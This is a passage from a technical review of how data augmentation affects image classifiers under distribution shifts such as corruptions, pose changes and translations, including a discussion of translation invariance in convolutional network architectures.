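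AugMix also fails the condition if taken literally, because it varies at most about a dozen continuous quantities per image, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. In their experiments, Yoo and Yoon used a looser test and measured how many augmented images fell close to the original. They compared AugMix with four other augmentations. RandAugment applies AutoAugment's operations at a single tuned strength, PixMix blends in other images, and DeepAugment and StyleAug use neural networks to restyle the image.

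| Augmentation | Share of augmented images within distance 0.5 | Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.5% |
| AugMix | 9.6% | 84.8% |
| RandAugment | 3.9% | 80.4% |
| PixMix | 0.15% | 89.4% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 68.1% |
| StyleAug | 0.00% | 69.5% |

Of the five augmentations, only the three that produced more than a negligible share of nearby images helped. But PixMix helped most, even though it produced far fewer nearby images than AugMix. On ImageNet, AugMix produced at least as many nearby images as any of the others but improved average accuracy under corruption by only 0.03 points, while DeepAugment improved it by 12.7.

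Some overall gains came with losses on other shifts. On a smaller version of ImageNet, AugMix raised average accuracy under corruption by 11.3 points but lowered accuracy under one type of adversarial attack by 4.1 points. On OfficeHome, where training and test images differ in visual style, PixMix lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 63.7%.

### The similarity objection

Removing the test corruptions from the augmentation may not make them truly unseen. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, point out that averaging several moved copies of an image closely resembles motion blur. In their first experiment, networks trained on overlaid geometric changes did much better on motion blur than the clean baseline, while networks trained on overlaid colour changes did no better.

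They then built a measure of how similar an augmentation is to a corruption. It uses the last hidden layer $h$ of a network trained without the augmentations under study. Each transformation $t$ gets a fingerprint, which is the average change it causes in that layer:

$$v(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(t(x))-h(x)\big]$$

The minimal sample distance is the distance from the corruption's average fingerprint to the nearest fingerprint among 100,000 sampled augmentations:

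$$d=\min_a\big\|v(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[v(c)]\big\|$$

They take the nearest sample instead of the average because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero.

Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 (1 would mean that ranking the combinations by distance or by error gives the same order). It was 0.90 for impulse noise but only 0.35 for pixelation and 0.27 for brightness. Distance is therefore a weak predictor of error on the two corruptions where Yin and colleagues' varied training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10.

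If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike the standard ones. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and, for each dataset, chose the ten least similar to the standard set. They adjusted the severities so that the baseline had about the same accuracy on both sets. The table shows each augmentation's gain over the baseline in percentage points. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the image.

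| Augmentation | CIFAR-10-C | Dissimilar CIFAR-10 set | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar ImageNet set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | +7.6 | +6.1 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| AugMix | +15.9 | +11.1 | +8.9 | +5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | +10.0 | +3.3 | +8.8 | +1.1 |

Every gain shrank, and Patch Gaussian's nearly disappeared on ImageNet. Five networks whose robustness came mainly from other methods showed no consistent drop between the two sets, so the new corruptions do not seem harder in general. Even the remaining gains depend on which corruptions are included. Without two of the ten new ImageNet corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would score about the same as the baseline, and AugMix would be about 3 points ahead.

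The objection also applies to AutoAugment, since much of its apparent robustness may come from training on something close to the test. Its gain of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10-C comes from a version that appears to have kept the operations that overlap with the test. Hendrycks and colleagues removed those operations and found a gain of only 3 points with the same type of network, though the two groups may have differed in other details.

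### What is left of the general gain

AugMix kept about 70% of its gain on the dissimilar CIFAR-10 corruptions and 60% on the ImageNet ones, so Mintun and colleagues do not dismiss the gains. They argue that a broad mixture of augmentations is more likely to contain something similar to a new corruption, and that a few similar examples are enough.

Networks trained on a fixed set of about 1,000 random AugMix transformations did as well as networks trained with the full method, which would normally generate around 5 million. Using only the transformations most similar to the test corruptions improved accuracy by about 1 point, while using only the least similar lowered it by about 5. So including dissimilar transformations in a mixture lowers accuracy only slightly, and one of them may resemble a corruption the network meets later.

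The results for single corruptions also support the view that variety protects against harm. On chromatic aberration, which misaligns an image's colours, the narrow augmentation Patch Gaussian lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 57.1% to 40.5%, averaged over ten training runs. The more varied AutoAugment and AugMix raised it from the same baseline to 68.2% and 80.8%.

Similarity can explain why Patch Gaussian failed to help with chromatic aberration, but not why it lowered accuracy by 17 points. The varied mixtures also caused some smaller losses. AutoAugment lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on rippled CIFAR-10 images, and AugMix by 1.3 points on ImageNet photographs with brown noise, which is mostly low-frequency.

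### Targeted augmentation

More varied augmentation can also destroy useful cues. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of identifying animals in photographs from fixed wildlife cameras. A network can learn to associate the exact arrangement of trees in the background with the animals that one camera often photographs, even though the arrangement is unrelated to species. But the background also shows whether the camera is in savanna or forest, which helps when the animal is blurred or partly hidden.

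The targeted augmentation randomises only the features that vary between cameras and do not predict the label. It cuts out the animal and pastes it onto another background from a camera that has also recorded that species. This changes the trees but roughly preserves the habitat.

Gao and colleagues analyse the idea in a linear model with unlimited images from each of $D$ training cameras. Let $p$ be the number of background features and $C$ the extra error on new cameras from ignoring the background altogether. Without augmentation, the expected extra error is at least

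$$C\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right)$$

when $D<p$. With 505 background features and 100 cameras, that is about $0.8C$. There are too few cameras to show which features matter, so the network learns accidental associations. Randomising all background features gives an extra error of exactly $C$, however many cameras there are. With targeted augmentation, the error falls towards zero roughly as $(\log D)/D$ once there are enough cameras for the useful features.

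In simulations with fewer images, randomising the whole background was better than no augmentation when there were few cameras and worse when there were many. Randomising does harm when an unaugmented model would have enough data to learn the useful cue that randomising removes.

Gao and colleagues tested this on wildlife photographs and birdsong recordings, where the background sounds also indicate habitat. The scores are for new cameras and microphones, on a scale of 0 to 100, with every species weighted equally.

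| Training | Wildlife photographs | Birdsong |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Random background from anywhere | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Random background from a suitable habitat | 36.5 | 37.8 |

Preserving the habitat, a useful cue, increased the gain, but with these data even the indiscriminate version did better than no augmentation. On tissue slides from a new hospital, randomising only the stain colour raised tumour-detection accuracy to 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best competing method.

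Targeted augmentation falls between a narrow augmentation and randomising everything that varies. It requires knowing which features predict the label and being able to alter the others separately. The wildlife experiment, for example, needed outlines of the animals.

### Generated images and large pretrained models

Newer work adds variety with generated images as well as altered ones. Siedel and colleagues, for example, used restyled synthetic images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, found that using a diffusion model's internal representations as an extra signal in adversarial training made classifiers more robust on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This benefit complemented that of the generated images. Like other results from adversarial training, this is only indirect evidence about shifts such as fog or translation.

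Augmentation improves large pretrained models less. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model without targeted augmentation, it scored 96.0% on the tissue slides and 43.5 on the wildlife photographs, higher than the smaller networks scored with targeted augmentation. Adding the augmentation raised these scores to 97.1% and 45.5.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) compares training methods for one vision transformer on image shifts that grow gradually stronger. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet made the transformer more robust. Self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without labels, helped more when fine-tuning followed it. More data may help partly because a larger training set already contains images like the shifted ones, which would make those shifts less new to the model.

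## How often augmentation harms an unseen shift

Individual cases, such as the drop in accuracy on fog after training on noise, show that augmentation can lower accuracy on an unseen shift, but they don't show how often this happens. Estimating the frequency requires testing several augmentations on several shifts and comparing each result with a clean baseline, which few experiments do.

### Unusual shapes and poses

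Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *OOD-CV*, collected photographs that each differ from the training images in one respect: the object's shape, pose or texture, its setting, or the weather. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on ten kinds of object, with and without each of three augmentations. The table shows the change from the baseline trained without augmentation, in percentage points.

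| Augmentation | Ordinary images | Shape | Pose | Texture | Setting | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style transfer | +1.2 | −0.4 | −1.2 | +2.7 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| AugMix | +2.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +5.9 | +3.9 | +6.0 |
| Adversarial training | −1.5 | −1.1 | −2.2 | +1.7 | +1.2 | +3.4 |

Accuracy rises in nine of the 15 entries for shifted images and falls in six, all of which involve shape or pose. A general decline in accuracy cannot explain the falls for style transfer and AugMix, because accuracy on ordinary images rose with both, but it might explain those for adversarial training.

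Zhao and colleagues also trained networks from scratch to estimate an object's orientation in space. Augmentation raised accuracy in ten of those 15 entries and lowered it in five. The drops were again only on shape and pose, and were at most 1.8 points. They write that augmentation slightly reduced performance on shape and pose in all their experiments, but their results contain one exception, where AugMix raised orientation accuracy on unusual shapes from 43.5% to 44.1%.

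These falls are small compared with chance variation. Every fall on shape is smaller than the margin Zhao and colleagues give for the matching baseline's accuracy on unusual shapes, which is 1.9 points either way for the classifier and 2.5 points for the orientation network. The three augmented classifiers also share one baseline, so if that baseline scored high by chance, all three would appear to have lost accuracy. Chance is a less likely explanation because the same pattern appears in a second task, but the harm is not well established.

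Zhao and colleagues suspect this happens because these augmentations mostly change an object's appearance and not its geometry. That would explain why the augmentations don't improve accuracy, but not why they lower it, though the drops are so small that there may be little to explain.

### Spillover between single transformations

A cleaner design is to train each network on one transformation and test it on all the others. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) did this with 18 transformations in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*. Six were geometric, six changed colour or tone, and six degraded the image. The images were photographs of objects pasted onto nature scenes, and the baseline network was trained on untransformed objects.

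They measured invariance instead of accuracy. If $h(x)$ is the network's last hidden layer for image $x$, the sensitivity to a transformation is

$$s=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x)-h(x')\|}$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ show the same object on the same background under two random versions of the transformation, while $x$ and $x'$ are any two images. A score of 0 means complete invariance, and a score of 1 means the transformation changes the representation as much as swapping the image for another would. The table gives average sensitivity on CIFAR-10 photographs.

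| Network | Trained on the tested transformation | Trained on a different one | Trained on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| VGG-11 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Vision transformer | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For three of the four networks, training on a different transformation made almost no difference to sensitivity on average. ResNet-18 became slightly more sensitive than its baseline, which would be mild harm, but the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2. On pasted objects it had not seen in training, a ResNet-18 became slightly less sensitive, at 0.39 compared with 0.42.

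Speicher and colleagues also published a heat map of the ResNet-18 results for each pair of transformations. They point out that training on rotation or shear also made networks more invariant to horizontal and vertical flips, but not the reverse. Training on either hue changes or conversion to grey made networks more invariant to the other.

One likely reason that training on rotations helped with flips, but not the reverse, is that the rotations covered the full circle. A vertical flip is the same as a horizontal flip followed by a half-turn, so the rotation training already included upside-down objects. Flip training includes only two versions of each object and nothing at the angles in between.

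In another experiment, they did measure accuracy. They trained networks on nested sets of one to eight transformations, then retrained the last layer and tested it with each of the sets. Accuracy fell as more of the tested transformations were missing from training. When none were missing, it was close to 100% however many extra transformations training had included, so learning unnecessary invariances did no harm here.

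Augmentation did lower accuracy when the extra invariance removed information that the test required. Speicher and colleagues pasted small pictures of ten objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs and kept the original labels. Training on these images raised accuracy on photographs with pasted objects from 89% to 97%. When they then retrained only the last layer to name the pasted object, accuracy was 15%, compared with 56% for a network that had never seen pasted objects in its main training. This experiment changed the task rather than shifting the images, but the cue-switching explanation depends on the same kind of loss.

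### Rankings of single augmentations

Most comparisons of single augmentations report an average over many shifts. Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet categories with each of 39 augmentations. They tested it on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and images with noise or blur. The clean baseline averaged 38.9% accuracy across these sets.

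Horizontal translation raised that average to 42.8%, and vertical translation raised it to 41.0%. Darkening the images raised it most. Some augmentations scored below the baseline. Elastic distortion, which makes the image look wavy, scored 3.5 points below it. Golpayegani and colleagues did not train a network on one direction of translation and test it on the other.

They report no repeated runs. Each augmented training set was twice the size of the original, so in the same 40 epochs the augmented networks trained for about twice as many steps as the baseline. The extra training could account for part of the gains, but it makes the drop in accuracy from elastic distortion harder to dismiss.

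The translations also raised accuracy on unaltered images by more than 3 points, so the networks may simply have become better in general. But all the published accuracies on unaltered images are multiples of 1/256, apart from rounding, which suggests that they come from a single batch of 256 images. If so, the margin of error is about 2 points for each network, and even the general improvement is uncertain.

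Golpayegani and colleagues also tested networks on images that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The networks that more often classified these images by shape usually did better on sketches and restyled images but worse on noise and other degradations. The average over 17 sets hides this trade-off, which would be expected if augmentation changes which cues a network uses.

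Whether an augmentation helps also depends on the dataset. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) tests each RandAugment operation separately on six datasets. In each dataset, some attribute of the test images, such as object colour, hospital or camera location, has values that never occurred in training. No operation greatly improved accuracy on every dataset. Inverting the colours improved accuracy on two sets of computer-drawn shapes but lowered it on photographs of toys, wildlife and objects on a robot arm.

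In one study, changing the colours of tissue slides from several hospitals harmed tumour detection at a new hospital, although it helped on most of the study's other datasets. Yet Gao and colleagues improved tumour detection at a new hospital by randomising only the stain colour. An augmentation's broad category, such as "colour", is therefore a poor predictor of its effect.

We cannot count cases of negative transfer from the results for single operations, because Wiles and colleagues plot each operation against the average of all the operations instead of a clean baseline. If the operations improved accuracy by 5 points on average, one that improved it by 2 would appear as a loss of 3.

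*ImageNet-X* (2022), which uses human descriptions of how ImageNet photographs vary, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It reports that random crops, colour changes and blur each improved robustness to some factors but always reduced it for others. The effects were often unexpected. Colour changes, for instance, helped with large objects as well as dark ones. But the paper measures robustness by dividing a network's error rate on images with a given factor by its overall error rate. If errors on small objects fall but overall errors fall proportionally more, the ratio for small objects rises even though accuracy on them has improved. Some of the reported losses may therefore not be negative transfer.

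*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) trained three types of network on one collection of leaf photographs and tested them on another. Strong augmentation raised the average macro-F1 over 18 combinations of network and dataset pair from 0.436 to 0.506. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed and false diagnoses, and weights every class equally. The result comes from one random seed. Moving to a new collection also changes many things at once, so augmentation could still have hurt performance on particular shifts.

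### Crops that help with rotated images

The strongest evidence that augmentation does not always harm accuracy on an unseen shift comes from Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*. They trained on rotated copies of one photograph from each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, then tested recognition of the same photographs at new angles. Adding horizontal flips or random crops to the training improved accuracy, even though neither can produce a rotation.

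Random crops helped much more than flips, and they also helped when the test used rotated versions of other CIFAR-10 photographs. Geiping and colleagues ran five trials and plotted the results with error bars, so these findings are better supported than most single-run comparisons.

However, every network, including the baseline, trained on rotated images, so rotation was not an unseen shift. The experiment shows that an unrelated augmentation can strengthen a tolerance the network is already learning, but crops might not help a network that has seen only upright images. The dataset also had only one photograph per category, so almost any added variety might have helped.

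Their other experiments used ordinary photographs and expressed the value of an augmentation as a number of extra training images. Let $f_0(n)$ be the accuracy of an unaugmented network trained on $n$ images, and $f_a(n)$ the accuracy with augmentation. The augmentation is then worth

$$v(n)=f_0^{-1}\big(f_a(n)\big)-n$$

extra images. One varied mixture, TrivialAug, was worth about 100,000 extra images when the training set had 50,000. In other words, it matched an unaugmented network trained on 150,000.

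On CIFAR-10-C, the stronger augmentations improved accuracy more than any number of extra ordinary images did. But this result is an average over corruptions, and TrivialAug draws on 14 changes of colour and geometry, some of which may resemble the corruptions. On ordinary test images, TrivialAug's advantage shrank as the training set grew, and Geiping and colleagues conclude that such mixtures become a hindrance with enough data. Wiles and colleagues, however, found that standard augmentations performed poorly when training data were scarce.

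Geiping and colleagues also suggest why an unrelated augmentation might help. Random alterations keep the adjustments to the network varied late in training, when an unaugmented network has nearly memorised its images. The augmented networks ended in flatter minima, which Yoo and Yoon's theory links to robustness. This benefit would not require the augmentation to resemble the test shift.

### Robot models

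Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, tested augmentation on two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, while training them further by trial and error in simulation. The training uses an actor, which outputs the movements, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow.

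The experiments used two augmentations. Overlay blends the camera image with a random photograph, and translation moves the 224-pixel image by up to 10 pixels. The table shows percentage-point changes in success rate when only the critic received altered images.

| Model | Augmentation | Textures | Lighting | Object layout | Camera viewpoint | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Overlay | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +9.4 | +27.1 |
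| π0.5 | Translation | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | +12.0 | +13.7 |
| π0.5 | Both | +1.5 | −2.1 | −0.8 | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Overlay | −3.1 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −5.4 | +8.9 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Translation | +2.7 | +4.8 | +14.8 | +19.4 | +8.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Both | −2.7 | +3.7 | +5.2 | +2.9 | +5.4 |

With one augmentation at a time, 14 of the 20 entries rise, two stay level and four fall. Grooten and Vanschoren conclude that each augmentation helps most with the shift it most resembles. Overlay, which changes appearance, did help both models most with sensor noise. Translation helped GR00T most with camera viewpoint, but it helped π0.5 slightly more with noise than with viewpoint.

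The better augmentation depended on the model. Overlay raised π0.5's average by 7.8 points and left GR00T's unchanged, while translation raised GR00T's by 10.0 and π0.5's by 5.0. Grooten and Vanschoren attribute this mainly to where each model had room to improve, since π0.5 was weakest on noise and GR00T on camera viewpoint.

On each model, using both augmentations gave a lower average than using the better one alone. But Yoo and Yoon found that adding AugMix to DeepAugment or StyleAug clearly improved robustness, because AugMix supplies images close to the original and the other two don't. They expect little benefit from combining DeepAugment with StyleAug.

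The largest fall, 5.4 points on camera viewpoint, amounts to about 20 of 376 tasks. If the tasks were independent samples, the difference would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could explain it. Each configuration also had only one training run. Testing the same model twice changed the average success rate by 0.06 points for π0.5 and 1.77 for GR00T, but retesting does not capture variation between training runs.

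These results are also only an indirect test of augmentation, because the actor, which controls the robot, never saw an altered image. In four other runs it did, and training collapsed, with success on the training tasks at 11% in one run and below 1% in the other three. Those low scores reflect a failure of training as a whole rather than a trade-off between shifts.

### How common the harm is

Three of these experiments provide a full set of results against a clean baseline.

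| Experiment | Comparisons | Rise | No change | Fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, recognising objects | 15 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 2.2 points |
| Zhao and colleagues, estimating orientation | 15 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1.8 points |
| Grooten and Vanschoren, one augmentation at a time | 20 | 14 | 2 | 4 | 5.4 points |

Accuracy or success falls in 15 of the 50 comparisons (30%). The median fall is 1.1 points and the median rise is 3.9. Harm looks even rarer with varied augmentation mixtures on CIFAR-10-C, where AugMix and AutoAugment lowered accuracy in only one of 30 comparisons.

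The true rate of harm in these three experiments is probably below 30%. If an augmentation had no effect on a shift, measured accuracy would still fall by chance about half the time, and most of the falls here are small enough to be due to chance. But researchers tend to test augmentations that are already popular because they work, and the count doesn't include strong noise and other narrow augmentations, which caused the largest losses in earlier experiments. The 30% is therefore a rough figure for common augmentations only.

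Similarity between an augmentation and a shift is the best guide to whether the augmentation will help. This fits most of the robot results, as well as the findings that training with rotation helps on flips and that hue and grey augmentation each help on the other shift. Similarity is a much poorer guide to harm, because an augmentation usually has little or no effect on accuracy under a dissimilar shift.

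Augmentations that change appearance did little to improve performance on unusual shapes and poses, though overlay did help π0.5 with new camera viewpoints. Geometric augmentations often helped with shifts in appearance. For example, translation improved performance on noisy images both for the robot models and in the ranking of 39 augmentations.

Vertical and horizontal translation should help each other by either standard, because both are geometric and they are nearly the same operation. In the moved-digit experiment, however, augmenting with one lowered accuracy on the other, which is an exception to the pattern. None of these larger studies tested that pair.

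## Whether building invariance into the architecture avoids the harm

Suppose a network gave exactly the same output for a digit and for every translated copy of it, whatever its weights. Each augmented image would then have the same loss as its original, so for all weights $\theta$

$$R_{\text{aug}}(\theta)=R(\theta)$$

As long as the digits stayed in the frame, vertical augmentation would not change what the network learned, and the network would be as accurate on horizontally moved digits as on unmoved ones. Augmenting with shifts in one direction therefore could not lower accuracy on shifts in the other.

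Most convolutional networks are not fully invariant to translation, although people often describe them as invariant by design. They skip positions when they downsample between layers, border effects encode where an object is, and some networks end in dense layers, which have separate weights for each position in the last feature map.

### Skipped positions

To save computation, most convolutional networks keep only every second position of some feature maps, which is called a stride of 2. The result then depends on whether a response falls on one of the kept positions, which in this example are 1, 3, 5 and 7.

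```
                      object at 4        object at 3
feature map           0 0 0 1 0 0 0      0 0 1 0 0 0 0
kept positions        0   0   0   0      0   1   0   0
sum                   0                  1
```

A one-pixel shift determines whether sampling keeps or drops the response, and global pooling cannot recover a dropped response. This is aliasing, the distortion caused by sampling fine detail too coarsely.

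The standard fix is to blur the map before skipping positions, as Richard Zhang proposed for convolutional networks. In the next example, Azulay and Weiss blur the same two maps with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. The activation function then subtracts 5 from each value and sets negative results to zero.

```
                      object at 4        object at 3
blurred map           0 1 4 6 4 1 0      1 4 6 4 1 0 0
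kept positions        0   4   4   0      1   6   1   0
sum                   8                  8
after activation      0   0   0   0      0   1   0   0
sum                   0                  1
```

Blurring makes the sums equal, but the activation function makes them differ again, so blurring guarantees invariance only in a linear network. (Azulay and Weiss print the last sum as 6, which does not change this conclusion.)

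Azulay and Weiss moved 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and checked whether the network's label changed. For one version of ResNet-50, the label changed for 14% of photographs cropped as in training and 29% of photographs shrunk and placed on a black background. For networks with blurring, the label still changed for about 15% of the shrunken photographs.

Azulay and Weiss also trained a network on CIFAR-10 that skipped no positions. It was exactly invariant to translation, even for images of a size it had never seen. Both it and a similar network with skipping were about 80% accurate. The extra computation makes this design impractical for large images.

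### Borders

A network that skips no positions can still detect where an object is if the object's responses reach the border. For example, in a row of four pixels, a filter might respond one place to the left of any bright pixel. If the bright pixel is on the far right, the response lands at the third position and global pooling returns 1. If it is on the far left, the response falls outside the map and pooling returns 0.

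*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* demonstrates this with a network that has a single filter followed by global pooling. The network learned to tell perfectly whether an image patch was in the top left or the bottom right corner, although the patch was identical in both positions.

Deeper networks can do this far from the border, because each layer carries the border's influence further inwards. In the same paper, a ResNet-18 could still tell the two locations apart with 128 pixels of black border around them, which is further than any pixel in a standard 224-pixel ImageNet input is from an edge (at most 112 pixels). The proposed remedy is wider padding, which lets every part of a filter pass over every pixel.

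### The network in the moved-digit experiment

*CIFAR10 CNN*, a page from the manual of the ConX neural-network library, lists the layers of what appears to be the same Keras example that Zhang and colleagues used. For 28-by-28-pixel digits, the layer sizes work out as follows.

| Layer | Size of each feature map | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, padded with zeros | 28 × 28 | 320 |
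| Convolution, no padding | 26 × 26 | 9,248 |
| Largest value in each 2 × 2 block | 13 × 13 | 0 |
| Convolution, padded with zeros | 13 × 13 | 18,496 |
| Convolution, no padding | 11 × 11 | 36,928 |
| Largest value in each 2 × 2 block | 5 × 5 | 0 |
| Dense layer of 512 units | – | 819,712 |
| Output layer | – | 5,130 |

This network has all three weaknesses. Its two pooling steps each halve the map, so a feature pattern can move intact only when the digit moves by a multiple of 4 pixels. Both zero padding and the absence of padding can reveal position. The dense layer holds about 92% of the weights, and nearly every one of those applies to only one position in the 5 × 5 map.

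Even if a digit moves by exactly 4 pixels, its pattern shifts to the next position, where the dense layer has different weights. So the design doesn't prevent vertical augmentation from changing weights the network needs for horizontally moved digits.

However, the filters, pooling blocks and padding all treat rows and columns alike, so the design does not explain why vertical augmentation did harm and horizontal augmentation did almost none. The difference must come from the digits, the details of training or chance.

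Biscione and Bowers found that replacing the dense layer with global pooling can let a network recognize objects in positions it wasn't trained on. They trained networks on small objects at the left edge of a large canvas and tested them on the same objects across the whole canvas. VGG16, a convolutional network with dense layers at the end, scored no better than chance. With global pooling after its convolutional layers, its accuracy was about 98%.

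ResNet-50 did poorly even though it has global pooling. Its accuracy varied across the canvas in a checkerboard pattern, which usually comes from skipped positions. Blurring and wider padding helped VGG16 only slightly, and only on some datasets. Of the networks trained from scratch, only DenseNet-121 did well on most datasets, and Biscione and Bowers could not identify why.

### What architecture adds to augmentation

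Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested small digit networks much like the one above, each with a dense layer of 100 units. Half trained on 50,000 centred digits. The other half trained on 12,500 digits, each in four translated versions, so both groups had the same number of images.

He measured how far a translation changed the network's output, relative to the typical difference between two classes. Every network trained on translated digits was less sensitive to translation than every network trained on centred ones. For example, a network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on translated digits, was less sensitive than one with two convolutional and two pooling layers trained on centred digits. Since all the networks had a dense layer, the experiment doesn't show what removing it would do.

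Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, compared a wider range of architectures. She put a plain 8-pixel border around each CIFAR image so that no translation cut anything off. She trained five networks with the image centred, then tested them with it in each of the 289 possible positions. The table shows percent accuracy on centred CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | No augmentation | Flips and 4-pixel crops | Strong augmentation without translation | Strong augmentation with 4-pixel crops |
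|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.9 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| ResNet-18, different normalisation | 91.5 | 96.0 | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| ResNet-18 with blurring | 92.6 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 97.8 |
| Transformer (CaiT) | 77.6 | 87.7 | 95.1 | 97.3 |
| Fully connected (ResMLP) | 80.0 | 87.7 | 91.9 | 96.0 |

Without augmentation, the loss of accuracy away from the centre depended heavily on the architecture. The standard ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 90.9% in the centre to 81.8% in the worst position. Changing how the network normalised its internal values cut the drop to 3.5 points, and blurring also reduced it. The transformer and the fully connected network lost as much as 30 to 50% of their accuracy.

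Random crops of up to 4 pixels nearly removed the problem for the convolutional networks. Trained with these crops, the ResNet-18 with different normalisation scored 96.0% in its best position and 95.6% in its worst, even though the test moved images twice as far as training did. Crops of a single pixel were almost as effective. The other two architectures also became much more tolerant of shifts, but they needed larger crops and stronger augmentation to come close to the convolutional networks.

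Strong augmentation that did not include translation raised the transformer's accuracy on centred images by 17 points but hardly reduced the share of accuracy it lost when the images moved. A model can therefore improve in general without becoming much more tolerant of translation.

Gunasekar trained on crops that moved images both vertically and horizontally. Her results show that training on small translations helps with larger ones, but not whether training on vertical shifts alone would help or harm horizontal accuracy. Her ResNets also end in global pooling, so they lack the layer that contributes most to the digit network's sensitivity to position.

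Later training can also erase learned tolerance, as Biscione and Bowers found when they continued training on objects in a single place. An exact invariance that holds for all weights cannot be lost this way.

### Exactly invariant networks

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, made subsampling consistent under translation. With a stride of 2, a network can keep either the odd or the even positions of a row. Ordinary networks always keep the same one of these two sets, while the paper's method, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps whichever set has the larger sum of squares.

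```
                      original           moved right by 1
feature map           0 2 5 1 0 0        0 0 2 5 1 0
odd positions         0   5   0          0   2   1
even positions        2   1   0          0   5   0
set kept              odd: 0 5 0         even: 0 5 0
```

Moving the map swaps the two sets, but the larger one stays the same. Ordinary subsampling would keep the odd positions both times and return 0 5 0 and then 0 2 1. Because the adaptive outputs differ only by a translation, the activation function treats them alike, which it does not do with blurred maps. A two-dimensional map has four sets instead of two.

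This gives exact invariance to cyclic translations, in which whatever leaves one edge re-enters at the opposite edge. The invariance requires global pooling at the end and convolutions that wrap around the edges instead of padding with zeros.

Chaman and Dokmanić measured consistency, the share of images that keep the same label after a random translation. On CIFAR-10, adaptive sampling raised a ResNet-18's consistency from 90.9% to 100% and its accuracy on unmoved images from 92.0% to 94.0%. Training included no translated images, and the network's consistency was already 100% before training.

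A network that gives an image the same label wherever it is shifted can still give the wrong label, though. On upside-down CIFAR-10 images, the consistency of a network trained with random translations fell to 84.9%, while that of a network with adaptive sampling stayed at 100%. Both networks labelled only about 45% of those images correctly.

The guarantee also fails when translation brings new content into the image. With zero padding and ordinary random crops, four networks with adaptive sampling had consistency of 92.5% to 95.2%, compared with 88.9% to 91.4% for standard networks.

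For digits on a black background, cyclic and ordinary translations are identical until the digit reaches an edge. An MNIST digit has a margin of about 4 pixels. Within that margin, vertical augmentation could not lower a network's accuracy on horizontal translations if the network were exactly invariant to cyclic translations. Zhang and colleagues probably tested much larger translations. Beyond the margin, vertical augmentation could still change what the network learns.

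### One-pixel moves in large models

When a camera turns slightly, one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new column enters on the other side. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated this by moving a 224-pixel crop by one pixel within a slightly larger photograph. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stayed visible in every crop.

They tested OpenCLIP, which learned from two billion image-text pairs; DINOv2, which learned from a very large set of unlabelled images; and AFC, a convolutional network that is exactly invariant to cyclic translations. To detect changes in a network's internal representation of an image, they found the most similar image among 1,300 others of the same class and checked whether a one-pixel move changed the match.

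The table shows the percentage of photographs affected. "Worst move" means that at least one of the possible one-pixel moves caused a change.

| Network | Nearest image changed, worst move | Label changed, worst move | Label changed, random move |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.7 | 13.6 | 5.5 |
| OpenCLIP | 43.0 | 14.6 | 5.6 |
| DINOv2 | 37.6 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| AFC | 10.2 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 4.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

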